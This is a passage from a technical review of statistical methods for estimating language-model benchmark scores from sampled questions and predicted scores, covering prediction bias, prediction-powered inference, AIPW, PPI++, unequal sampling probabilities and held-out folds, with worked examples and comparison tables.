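Zhang and colleagues then compared similarity with each method's error. They first divided the error by √(μ(1 − μ)), because accuracy is easier to estimate for a model that gets almost everything right or wrong. Less similar targets had larger errors under almost every method except the plain average. For the simple regression, the correlation was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. This relationship is consistent but fairly weak, so an evaluator can treat low similarity as a warning sign but can't use it to predict how large the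 error will be.

The correction in AIPW does not remove this dependence. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 questions had a lower average error than plain sampling with 100, but a higher one for the least similar targets. Its predictions are less informative about such models, so its estimates vary more, even though the correction keeps their average close to the true value.

An evaluator can estimate similarity from the sampled questions, but needs a reasonably large sample. The 0.32 in the example would have a standard error of about 0.15 with 50 questions and about 0.05 with 500. An error of 0.05 is small enough to tell whether the target is much less similar to the source models than they are to one another.

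### The case for uncorrected methods

Bowyer and colleagues are more positive about uncorrected prediction, mainly because they want to use it to score training checkpoints and other non-frontier models, which resemble models a developer has already run in full. Their best method, mRMR++, selects questions with mRMR and then fits a regression that can also weight pairs of questions, since getting both right may be more informative than the two results separately.

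They tested it on seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard, with 30 source models and 10% of each benchmark's questions. They also included AIPW and repeated the test with stronger targets. The average errors in points were:

| Method | Similar targets | Top 30%, trained on bottom 50% | Top 30%, trained on bottom 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mRMR++ | 1.54 | 10.54 | 7.58 |
| GP-IRT | 1.85 | 3.67 | 3.43 |
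| AIPW | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.85 |
| Plain sample average | 2.80 | 3.12 | 3.15 |
| Anchor Points | 3.77 | 9.04 | 7.52 |

On similar targets, mRMR++ has about two thirds of AIPW's error, and GP-IRT also clearly beats AIPW. So correcting the predictions noticeably increases the error when they are already good. Anchor Points is an exception, since it does worse than the plain average even on these targets.

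On stronger targets, every uncorrected method tested does worse than the plain average. The last column is closer to an evaluator's real position, because the source models reach the level where the targets begin. The error of mRMR++ falls from 10.5 points to 7.6, which is still more than twice that of random sampling. AIPW has the lowest error, but its difference from the plain average is within the experiment's uncertainty.

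mRMR++ underestimates strong targets by different amounts, so their ranking suffers too. On similar targets, it puts about 8% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the plain average. When it is trained on the bottom half and tested on stronger targets, it gets the order wrong for 24% of pairs, while the plain average stays at 12%.

Bowyer and colleagues also removed a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Google's, from the source models and tested on that family. mRMR++ remained the most accurate method, and its error barely changed, from 1.52 points to 1.50. GP-IRT's error rose only from 1.83 to 2.08. This suggests that a new developer is much less of a problem than a new level of ability, at least among the open models on this leaderboard, which may share a lot of training data.

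Their plots show some of the same weakness even on similar targets, where the estimates tend to be too low for the strongest models and too high for the weakest. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their selected questions for a model much better or worse than the source models, because it might pass or fail all of them.

### Tests on newer models

Both sets of experiments above sort models by accuracy rather than release date, and an old large model can easily outscore a recent small one. *Random Is Almost Enough?*, from November 2026, includes a test in which every source model came out before every target. It also includes one in which the source models come from the lowest-scoring 75% and the targets from the top 25%.

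The paper's own method, BestRand, uses no predictions in its estimate. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random pool of questions, four times as large as the sample needed.
2. Run five existing models, called probes, on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random samples from the pool and keep the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool.
4. Run the target on that sample and report its plain average.

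This avoids samples that happen to be unusually easy or hard. If the probes are poor guides to the target, the method loses some of its advantage over random sampling, but it uses no predicted scores that could bias the result. The probe runs take extra compute, but the evaluator can reuse them for many target models.

With 20% of the questions, the average errors in points were:

| Method | Newer targets | Stronger targets | Weaker targets | New model families |
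| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BestRand | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.70 |
| Random sample | 2.01 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.97 |
| TinyBenchmarks (GP-IRT) | 2.27 | 2.46 | 3.03 | 2.20 |
| Anchor Points | 8.23 | 5.63 | 6.96 | 7.26 |

Random sampling beats both learned methods in every column. But the paper's main tests used only five source models, far too few to fit an item response model well. Even in the test with no deliberate shift, on 44 text benchmarks, TinyBenchmarks had an error of 2.26 points against 2.11 for random sampling, so its error of 2.27 on newer models may have little to do with their being new. With hundreds of source models, the best learned methods roughly matched BestRand, but that comparison did not use newer target models.

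The column for weaker targets shows that predictions can also be inaccurate when the model being tested is weaker than the models used to train the predictor. TinyBenchmarks did worst there, with an error of about 3 points. Evaluators who use a predictor trained on strong models to test small models, or models damaged by compression, should be as careful as those who use a predictor trained on weak models to test a frontier model.

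Predictors can also use the text of a model's answers, not only whether they are right. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, also from November 2026) converts questions and answers into lists of numbers that capture their meaning. Its method, the Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS), compares models by how similarly they answer similar questions, so the models need not have answered the same ones. It estimates a target model's score on a task from the scores of the five most similar source models.

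On 18 HELM tasks with 93 models, PKPS was off by 13.7 points on average when the target answered one question per task, compared with 29.2 for the plain average. With eight questions per task, the plain average was more accurate, with an error of 9.2 points compared with 10.9 for PKPS. Helm and colleagues attribute this to bias that remains in PKPS after the noise in the plain average has fallen. The same crossover appears in the break-even calculation, but here it occurs at a much smaller sample size because the bias is so large. A blend of the two estimates did better than either, with an error of 7.3 points.

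On a second collection of 16 tasks and 45 models, PKPS was still ahead at eight questions, with 6.0 points against 8.1, so the reversal isn't universal.

Helm and colleagues made the test harder by removing all models by the target's developer from the source models, but they did not test on newer or stronger models. The unblended method averages five source models' scores, so it must underestimate any target that is stronger than every source model.

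### Benchmarks that were never run

Some predictors estimate a model's score on a benchmark without running any of its questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents BenchPress, which uses a low-rank model to fill in the missing entries in a table of whole-benchmark scores. The table covers 133 benchmarks, and only 23% of its entries have a reported score.

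For a benchmark that the target hasn't run, f is zero, so the error (1 − f)b is the full prediction bias. There is also no real score for checking or correcting the prediction, so an evaluator has to judge its reliability from other evidence. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* examines whether the error on a benchmark is related to features such as how widely models' scores vary and how well a low-rank model fits them. It also hides half of the relevant data to test whether the predictions get worse. It then combines the useful signals with how much several predictors disagree to estimate how reliable each prediction is.

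Disagreement among the predictors is a useful warning that their predictions may not fit the model being tested. Agreement is weaker evidence of a good fit, because predictors that all learned from the same older models may all underestimate a new one by about the same amount.

Running even a few questions may be better than running none. Helm and colleagues tested low-rank completion on their HELM tasks, with half of the scores visible. Its average error was 10.5 points with all 93 models and 13.9 points with 10. Simply averaging eight random questions per task gave an error of 9.2 points. On their second collection, low-rank completion had an error of 9.6 points with all 45 models, compared with 8.1 for eight random questions. Running eight multiple-choice questions costs little, but running eight agent tasks could cost much more.

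### A rehearsal on past models

Before paying to run the target at all, an evaluator can use the source models' results to rehearse the evaluation:

1. Sort the source models by release date and set aside the newest as mock targets.
2. Fit the predictor to the older models only.
3. For each mock target, draw n random questions, reveal its scores on those alone, and compute both the naive pooled estimate and the plain average.
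4. Subtract the mock target's true benchmark accuracy from each estimate, keeping the sign, and repeat with a few hundred samples.

The average signed error measures how biased each estimate is for each mock target. The sign matters because a predictor that underestimates every newer model by 5 to 8 points will probably underestimate the next one too. If the errors are equally large but vary in direction, the direction of the next error is much harder to predict.

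The rehearsal should reproduce the gap between the source models and the real target. If the target seems to be 10 points better than any model on the leaderboard, the mock targets should be about 10 points better than the models used to train the predictor. If there are too few recent models, the evaluator can sort the models by accuracy instead, as Zhang and colleagues did.

A random division of the source models is not a substitute because, like the blending weight in tinyBenchmarks, it reflects only the bias for models similar to the source models. In the experiments of Bowyer and colleagues, a random division would have favoured mRMR++, with an error of 1.5 points, and would not have shown its error of 10.5 points on stronger targets.

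Even a good rehearsal on past models can only reveal problems that those models had. If the model being tested is the first to use a training method that helps mostly on hard questions, no past model will have shown the effect. An agent benchmark with only a dozen past results may also have too few models to set any aside for the rehearsal.

### Measuring the bias on a random sample

The most direct check uses the target's own answers. Draw a random sample of questions, run the target on them, and average P − S. This average is an unbiased estimate of the prediction bias b on the questions that haven't been run, and its standard error is

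s / √(n(1 − f))

where s is the standard deviation of P − S from question to question. With right-or-wrong scores s is usually large, because even a good prediction of 0.7 is off by 0.3 when the model succeeds and by 0.7 when it fails. A value of 0.40 is plausible for a model with 70% accuracy and a moderately good predictor.

The evaluator with 10,000 questions sampled 500, and the target got 72.2% of them right. If the predictions for those 500 questions average 73.5%, the average difference is 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.40 / √(500 × 0.95), or 1.8 points. The 95% interval for b therefore runs from −2.3 to 4.9 points. The predictor appears to pass because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes 3 points, a bias large enough to make the naive pooled estimate worse than the plain average.

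This check requires a random sample, since specially chosen questions can hide the bias. It also requires a predictor that has not been trained on the answers used to check it. For example, a Rasch model fitted to the sampled questions would show an average difference of zero on them, even if its predictions for other questions were poor.

The simplest solution is to divide the sample at random, fit the target's ability on one half and compare P with S on the other. With a Rasch model, swapping the halves and averaging the two results to use every question would defeat the purpose, because the two differences between P and S would nearly cancel. If the first half happens to have the higher scores, the predictions will be too high for the second half and too low for the first by about the same amount.

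Methods that predict only the full score have no P for each question, so an evaluator can instead compare the predicted full score with the plain average of a separate random sample. This test is less sensitive because it doesn't adjust for the sample being easier or harder than the full benchmark by chance.

### The smallest bias that a sample can detect

A check is of little use if it would miss the biases that matter. By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detect a real problem 80% of the time. The smallest bias a check can detect at this standard is about 2.8 standard errors. The table gives this bias for a benchmark of 10,000 questions with s = 0.40. For comparison, the last column gives the break-even bias from the previous section for a model with 70% accuracy.

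| Sampled questions | Standard error of the average difference (points) | Smallest bias detected 80% of the time (points) | Break-even bias (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.7 | 15.9 | 6.5 |
| 200 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

A sample of 50 is enough to detect only very bad predictors. PCA's average error on stronger targets is about 15 points, and this sample would detect a bias of that size roughly three-quarters of the time. A sample of 200 would almost always detect it, but neither sample is likely to detect a bias of 3 points.

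As the number of questions grows, the values in the last two columns both shrink in proportion to 1 / √(n(1 − f)), so the smallest detectable bias is always about 2.4 times the break-even bias. At any sample size, the check will therefore often miss a range of biases large enough to make pooling a mistake. A better predictor narrows this range somewhat by reducing s, but can't eliminate it.

The limits are tighter on small benchmarks. The quantity n(1 − f) is at most N/4, which is 125 for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Even after running half of the tasks, an evaluator could reliably detect only a bias of 10 points or more in the predictions for the other half. A 10-point bias would shift the pooled estimate by 5 points.

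Checking a suspect group of questions separately can make a bias easier to detect. In the LiveCodeBench example, the predictor was 7 points too low on hard problems, which made it 2.3 points too low overall. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions with the same pattern, a random sample of 1,000 would reveal the overall bias only about 40% of the time. The roughly 333 hard questions in that sample would reveal the 7-point bias about 86% of the time. The evaluator should choose such groups before checking the predictions, because searching through 20 groups will produce about one false alarm on average even if the predictor is unbiased.

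A failed check is a good reason not to pool, but passing is only weak evidence that the predictions are unbiased unless the sample is large. For a model that may be stronger than its predecessors, it makes more sense to assume some bias and subtract the measured average of P − S from the predictions, even if that average is not clearly different from zero.

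## Correcting the estimate with real scores from a random sample

The corrected estimate starts from the average prediction and removes the average error measured on a random sample:

corrected estimate = (average of P over all N questions) + (average of S − P over the n sampled questions)

Suppose the evaluator with 10,000 questions draws a fresh random sample of 500, and the model gets 350 of them right.

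1. Average the predictions for all 10,000 questions. Here that gives 0.740.
2. Average S − P on the 500 sampled questions. The real scores average 0.700 and the predictions 0.735, so the difference is −0.035.
3. Add the two: 0.740 − 0.035 = 0.705.

The corrected estimate is 70.5%. The plain average of the 500 real scores is 70.0%, and the naive pooled estimate would be 73.8%.

The same sum can instead start from the plain average of 70.0%. The predictions average half a point less on the sampled questions than on the whole benchmark, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder. The correction therefore adds half a point. Even a badly biased predictor can be useful here, because if every prediction were 20 points too high, the error would cancel in the comparison between the sample and the benchmark.

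### Proof that the estimate is unbiased

Suppose the evaluator fixes every prediction before drawing the sample. Each question then has a fixed value of S − P, which the evaluator sees only for sampled questions. Every question is equally likely to be drawn, so the sample average of S − P, averaged over all possible samples, equals its average over the whole benchmark, which is μ minus the average prediction. Adding the benchmark's average prediction to the sample average therefore gives an estimate that averages to μ over all possible samples.

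Suppose a benchmark has three questions and the model gets two of them right, so its mean score μ is 0.667. The predicted scores average 0.7, and the evaluator can run only one question.

| Question drawn | S | P | S − P | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Two of the three estimates are impossible values for an accuracy, but the average of all three is exactly 0.667. An unbiased estimator can still give individual estimates that are far from the true value.

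The proof holds even if the predictions are poor. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the same argument to opinion surveys, where an AI model predicts the answers of people who were not interviewed. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states that a poor predictor may reduce precision but does not introduce bias.

### The prediction weight and the variance

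The evaluator can also rely on the predictions only partly, by giving them a weight λ:

corrected estimate = (average of S on the sample) + λ × (average of P over all questions − average of P on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and λ = 0 gives the plain sample average. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because the difference in brackets averages to zero over repeated samples.

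To find the variance, regroup the terms as λ times the overall average of P, plus the sample average of S − λP. The first part is the same whichever questions the evaluator draws. The second is an ordinary sample average, so its variance has the same form as the plain average's, with S − λP in place of S:

variance = (1 − f) × Var(S − λP) / n

Var(S − λP) = Var(S) − 2λ Cov(S, P) + λ² Var(P)

Var is the variance from question to question. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the model tends to do better on questions with higher predictions. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the weight with the lowest variance:

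best λ = Cov(S, P) / Var(P)

This is also the slope of the line that best predicts S from P. Substituting it into the expansion gives Var(S) − Cov(S, P)² / Var(P), which equals (1 − ρ²) × Var(S), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real scores. A fraction 1 − ρ² of the plain average's variance therefore remains.

If ρ = 0.7 in the example, 51% of the variance remains, and the 95% interval narrows from about ±3.9 points to ±2.8. Plain sampling would need about 935 questions to get an interval that narrow. But a correlation of 0.7 is high for right-or-wrong scores. The moderately good predictor in the previous section, whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.40, would have a correlation of about 0.49 if its best weight were 1, and its interval would be ±3.4 points.

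The best weight depends on how spread out the predictions are. At 70% accuracy, the real scores have a standard deviation of 0.46. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.40, the best weight is 0.7 × 0.46 / 0.40, or 0.80, and the estimate becomes 70.4%. A weight of λ = 1 would widen the interval only from ±2.8 to ±2.9 points. With a poor predictor, the weight matters much more, and λ = 1 can be worse than ignoring the predictions.

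### One formula with several names

Statisticians have developed this correction more than once. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) traces it to survey sampling in the 1970s, where it is called the difference estimator. The generalized regression estimator (GREG), also from survey sampling, adds the weight.

Robins and colleagues introduced AIPW in 1994 in research on missing data. The method, which held up best on stronger target models in the experiments described earlier, treats the questions the model has not answered as missing outcomes.

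*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to machine learning. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also corrects estimates of medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and it works with any predictor fitted on separate data. The original paper states that its estimator for an average is the difference estimator, though Mozer complains that the PPI literature doesn't fully acknowledge its roots.

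PPI has no adjustable weight on the predictions, so poor predictions can make its intervals wider than those from the real scores alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added such a weight, λ, and a way to estimate its best value from the data.

| Name | Field | Weight λ in this section's notation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference estimator | survey sampling | 1 |
| GREG | survey sampling | slope of S on P in the sample |
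| AIPW | missing data, causal inference | 1 |
| PPI | machine learning | 1 / (1 − f), slightly above 1 |
| PPI++ | machine learning | estimated to minimise the variance |

PPI's weight looks odd because PPI averages the predictions only over questions the model has not answered. In the example, this changes the estimate from 70.50% to 70.53%. PPI++ compensates by including an extra factor of 1 / (1 + n/N) in its best weight, where N counts only the unanswered questions. This factor equals 1 − f, or 0.95 here. A program that follows the PPI++ paper would therefore report a weight of 0.76 where the formula above gives 0.80, but the two weights lead to the same estimate.

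The variance formulas differ more, because survey statisticians treat the list of questions as fixed, while PPI treats the questions as random draws from an unlimited population. PPI's standard interval therefore leaves out the factor 1 − f and adds a term for the chance that the benchmark is unusually easy or hard. With λ = 1 in the example, it would be ±3.1 points instead of ±2.9. The narrower interval suits benchmark accuracy, and the wider one suits generalized accuracy, provided the benchmark is a random sample from the larger population of questions.

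### Early uses in model evaluation

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) were among the first to apply PPI to model evaluation, although they cite an earlier machine translation study that combined human ratings with automatic metrics in a similar way. In one experiment, they estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet from a few labelled images. For P, they used the probability that each classifier assigned to its chosen label.

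Across 250 random splits of the data, the corrected estimates had a lower mean squared error than the plain average at every sample size. The effective sample size was about 50% larger, which by the formula above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. Tuning the weight made little difference. Gains also reached 50% in a second experiment, which used GPT-4's judgments to supplement human votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

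Both experiments need fewer labels but just as many model runs, since the classifier must process an image to produce a confidence score. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a low-rank model to predict a model's scores from other models' results, so a skipped question takes almost no compute. On five text-generation benchmarks, its corrected intervals were up to 30% narrower than those from the plain average. A 30% reduction needs a correlation of about 0.71, so the ±2.8 points in the worked example is close to *CollabEval*'s best result.

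*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that, for an LLM judge that accepts or rejects each answer, the best weight is the rate at which humans approve the answers the judge accepted minus the rate at which they approve those it rejected. The judge described earlier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the model being evaluated is right half the time, humans would approve 75% of the accepted answers and 12.5% of the rejected ones, so the best weight is 0.625. With this weight, the estimate has 62.5% of the plain average's variance, compared with 76% for λ = 1.

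An evaluator could also correct a judge by estimating its two error rates and solving for the accuracy:

μ = (average verdict − a) / (1 − a − r)

where a and r are again the shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, originally a method for medical tests. If the judge is weak, the denominator is small and magnifies every sampling error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with 10% of the votes, or fewer than 50, as the sample. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. The ordinary interval from the sampled votes alone would have been about 25 points wide, so judges this weak were no help.

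### Unequal sampling probabilities

An evaluator may want to run more of the questions on which the predictions are least reliable. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, do this by sampling more heavily where the predictor is uncertain. If question i has probability πᵢ of entering the sample, the corrected estimate becomes

(average of P over all N questions) + (1/N) × sum over sampled questions of (Sᵢ − Pᵢ) / πᵢ

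Question i contributes (Sᵢ − Pᵢ) / πᵢ with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, so it contributes Sᵢ − Pᵢ on average, and the earlier proof still applies. If every πᵢ equals n/N, the formula reduces to the original one.

For example, suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 questions are about coding, and the evaluator runs 300 of these and 200 of the other 8,000. The probabilities are 0.15 and 0.025. If S − P averages −0.08 on the sampled coding questions and −0.02 on the others, the correction is

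(300 × (−0.08) / 0.15 + 200 × (−0.02) / 0.025) / 10,000 = −0.032

An evaluator who forgot the probabilities and simply averaged S − P over the 500 questions would subtract 5.6 points instead of 3.2.

Very small sampling probabilities are risky. If a question with a probability of 0.001 enters the sample and its prediction is off by 0.9, that question alone moves the estimate by 9 points. Skalnes and Oberst (2026) found in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* that sampling probabilities based on a very bad predictor can give a higher variance than equal probabilities.

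Skalnes and Oberst also criticise the usual way of drawing such a sample, which decides separately at random whether to include each question, so the sample size varies. In the coding example, a design that aims for 500 questions would have a sample size with a standard deviation of about 21. They proved that using the same probabilities with a fixed sample size never gives an estimate with higher variance in large samples, and that it helps most when the predictions are badly calibrated.

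### Samples that are not random

If the evaluator picks the questions by hand, or runs only the most typical question in each cluster, as tinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points do, most questions have no chance of being run. The correction can never include the prediction errors on those questions, however the evaluator weights the others.

Clusters don't bias the estimate if the evaluator draws questions at random within each one and uses the resulting selection probabilities. An evaluator who has already run 100 chosen questions can also keep them. Those questions have a selection probability of 1. If the evaluator draws 400 of the remaining 9,900 at random, each of the 9,900 has a selection probability of 400/9,900. The unequal-probability formula combines the two groups correctly, provided the evaluator fixed the choice of the 100 in advance.

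The same problem arises when humans check only the answers on which an LLM judge seems unsure. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that a simple average of these checks can remain biased even with infinitely many of them. Dividing each check's result by the probability that the answer was checked removes the bias.

Sometimes nobody knows how likely each task was to get a real score. Suppose 40 of the 500 sampled runs crash, mostly on long tasks that the model would have failed. If S − P averages −0.035 on the 460 completed runs and would have averaged −0.40 on the 40 crashed ones, the average for the full sample is −0.064. Using only the completed runs then makes the corrected estimate 2.9 points too high. The best remedy is to rerun the crashed tasks, or to score them as failures if the benchmark's rules require it.

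Otherwise the evaluator has to estimate how likely each kind of task was to produce a score. AIPW is then doubly robust, which according to *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) means that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow if either the estimated probabilities or the predictions are right. Correct probabilities make up for bad predictions. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of task, their errors average to zero however the kinds are weighted. If both the probabilities and the predictions are wrong, the estimate can remain biased.

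The sample must also reflect the predictor's errors on the model being tested. Mozer warns that providers sometimes update their language models without notice, so one version of an LLM judge may grade the sampled answers and another version the rest. Using one correction for two models causes a similar problem. The judge with lopsided errors described earlier scored one model 3 points too high and a stronger one 3 points too low. Pooling equal samples from both models gives an average error of zero, so the correction does nothing. Measuring the correction separately for each model would help, even without more human grades, which would not solve the problem on their own.

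### Fitting the predictor on the scores that correct it

The proof also fails if the predictor has learned from the scores used to measure its errors. For example, a predictor might memorise the target's 500 real scores and use the source models' average, 60%, for every other question. S − P is then zero for every question in the sample, so the correction is zero. If the target's true accuracy is 70%, the estimate is 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 60 = 60.5%, and the apparent standard error is also zero.

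Real predictors seldom memorise so completely, and those with only one or two fitted numbers add little bias in a large sample. The weight λ is one such number. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* notes that the estimate is exactly unbiased only if λ does not depend on the real scores, but PPI++ and GREG both calculate λ from them. The resulting bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 500 questions the bias is usually negligible. A low-rank model with many fitted numbers per target, or a neural network, needs more care.

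The safest predictor uses nothing from the target model. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) tested phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft, by sorting about 4,400 models by release date and building its predictions only from the older half. Phi-4 and all the models fine-tuned from it were in the newer half. However, such a predictor can't adjust to the target's own strengths.

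If the predictor does learn from the target's answers, splitting the sample into a fitting half and a correction half, as in the earlier check, restores the guarantee but leaves only 250 questions for the correction. With ρ = 0.7, the interval is then about ±4 points, no narrower than the interval from the plain average of all 500 scores.

### Held-out folds

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this waste by rotating the roles. With 500 sampled questions and ten folds, the procedure is:

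1. Divide the sample at random into ten folds of 50.
2. For each fold, fit the predictor on the other 450 questions. Use it to predict the 50 held-out scores and the scores on the 9,500 questions that the model has not answered.
3. Average the ten sets of predictions for the 9,500 questions.
4. Add the average of S − P over all 500 sampled questions, using for each one the prediction made while its fold was held out.

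Zrnic and Candès assume in their proof that the unanswered questions are separate draws from a population, but a similar argument works for a fixed benchmark. In each fold, once the 450 questions used for fitting are set aside, the 50 held-out questions and the 9,500 unanswered ones are a random division of the remaining 9,550. Over repeated divisions, the predictions have the same average on both groups, so their errors cancel. This leaves the average real score on a random set of 50 questions, which is unbiased for μ.

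The previous section warned against averaging over swapped halves when checking a Rasch model, because the differences between P and S nearly cancel. Averaging this way is harmless in an estimate. The differences cancel because fitting the model's ability has already adjusted the predictions to match the real scores.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on deforestation in the Amazon, using satellite images of the whole forest and between 319 and 957 labels from field visits. Held-out folds gave narrower intervals than a single split, and the intervals varied less from one random division of the data to another. Folds also allow more complex predictors. Without folds, the usual proofs have to limit how flexible the predictor can be, according to *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

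When Fisch and colleagues evaluate several target models at once, they hide each fold's questions for all the targets together, so a prediction for one target never draws on another target's answer to the same question.

### Predicting each score from earlier ones

The evaluator can also run the questions in random order and predict each score using only the answers so far:

1. Fit the predictor to the target's earlier answers and predict every question that it has not yet answered.
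2. Draw one of those questions at random, run it and calculate S − P.
3. Add up the real scores from earlier questions, the predictions for all the remaining questions, and S − P multiplied by the number of remaining questions. Divide the total by N.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then average the results of all the steps.

At each step, the evaluator finalizes the predictions before drawing the question, so that step's estimate is unbiased regardless of what happened earlier. A single estimate can be far off, but the errors of different steps are uncorrelated, so averaging 500 estimates reduces the scatter in much the same way as averaging 500 real scores.

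The first few predictions will be poor because the predictor has been fitted to only a few answers. The evaluator can give these early steps less weight, as long as the weights don't depend on the results. Refitting a low-rank model 500 times takes little compute if the question lists are frozen, since only the target's own short list changes. The approach is also valid if the evaluator uses earlier answers to set the probabilities for the next draw, provided the evaluator applies the unequal-probability correction.

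### GLIDE

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, an open-source Python library for these corrections. It includes PPI++, as well as a version that corrects each group of questions separately and the estimate for unequal sampling probabilities. It also has tools for drawing the samples. Its standard intervals need at least about 50 real scores, or 50 per group if the evaluator corrects groups separately. For smaller samples, GLIDE offers intervals based on resampling the data.

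Martinon and colleagues tested the correction on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that human experts have labelled as safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the judge and called 65.5% of the conversations risky, while the experts labelled 52.5% risky. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels was 0.59. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, computed the estimates, and repeated this 1,000 times.

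The judge's verdicts alone gave narrow intervals that hardly ever contained the true rate. PPI++ removed the 13-point bias, and its 90% interval was 13.7 points wide on average, compared with 16.4 for the 100 labels alone. The effective sample size was about 143. Correcting each of five application areas separately and drawing more labels from the areas where the judge's verdicts varied most raised it to about 157.

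GLIDE assumes that the predictor was fitted on separate data. This is true of an off-the-shelf judge like the one in the R-Judge test, but an evaluator who fits a low-rank model to the target's sampled answers would have to add the held-out folds.

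## Deciding whether corrected predictions are worth using

A corrected estimate has no bias, but it can still have a large error. The correction compares the average prediction on the sample with the average over the whole benchmark, and that comparison has its own sampling error. If the predictions follow the real scores closely, this error largely cancels the sampling error in the sample's average real score. If they don't, the correction adds noise, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the predictions.

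### How good the predictions have to be

At full weight (λ = 1), the variance formula from the previous section has S − P where the plain average has S. The correction therefore helps only if Var(S − P) is below Var(S), which means

Var(P) < 2 Cov(S, P)

The covariance is ρ × sd(S) × sd(P), where sd is the standard deviation from question to question. Dividing both sides by 2 × sd(S) × sd(P) gives

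ρ > sd(P) / (2 × sd(S))

So the correlation between the predictions and the real scores must exceed half the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to that of the real scores, sd(S). At 70% accuracy, sd(S) is 0.46. An LLM judge's right-or-wrong verdicts vary about as much as the real scores, so their correlation must exceed about 0.5. For predicted probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is only 0.22. For ratings from 1 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is 2.2. No correlation can be that high, so these ratings always make the estimate worse at full weight.

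With the best weight, the corrected estimate can't do worse than the plain average, and it is as precise as a plain average over 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many questions. The table compares this gain with the gain at full weight when P and S have equal spreads. The last column gives the number of questions a plain average would need to match a corrected estimate from 500 questions, on a benchmark of 10,000.

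| Correlation ρ | Gain at the best weight | Gain at λ = 1, equal spreads | Plain questions matching 500 corrected ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 547 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 656 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 935 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2,169 |

The last column is a little below 500 times the gain because a larger plain sample also leaves less of the benchmark unmeasured. If n′ is the matching number of plain questions, then

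1/n′ = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N

A correlation of 0.3 sounds useful but saves fewer than 50 questions here.

### Scores on the wrong scale

*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* shows how much giving predictions full weight can harm an estimate. Its experiment used two public benchmarks for testing automatic evaluators, which score language models' answers. On PPE Human Preference, the goal was to estimate how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other models. On PPE Correctness, each item was a pair of answers from one model, one right and one wrong, and the goal was to estimate how often the first was right. The questions came from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. All the real labels were known, so the experiment hid most of them at random, computed each estimate, and repeated this 200 times.

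With 100 labels on PPE Human Preference, the plain average had a mean squared error of 0.0014, which is a typical error of about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. AIPW, which gives the raw scores full weight, had a mean squared error of 0.44 (a typical error of 66 points), and PPI had 0.50 (70 points). Both methods did almost as badly on PPE Correctness.

A few evaluators caused most of the losses, and the largest were with Skywork and Athene. With ArmoRM, all the main methods had similar errors. The next table averages the ratio of each method's error to PPI's across evaluators, so the worst evaluators have less influence on the average. The intervals were meant to have 90% coverage.

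| Method, with 100 labels | Human Preference: squared error relative to PPI | Coverage | Correctness: squared error relative to PPI | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real labels alone | 0.30 | 91% | 0.35 | 93% |
| PPI | 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 | 90% |
| AIPW | 0.92 | 90% | 0.77 | 91% |
| PPI++ | 0.30 | 91% | 0.33 | 93% |
| Linear rescaling | 0.30 | 91% | 0.31 | 93% |

PPI and AIPW had good coverage even here, because their intervals were wide enough to reflect their errors. An evaluator who checked only coverage would not notice that the predictions had made the estimate much worse.

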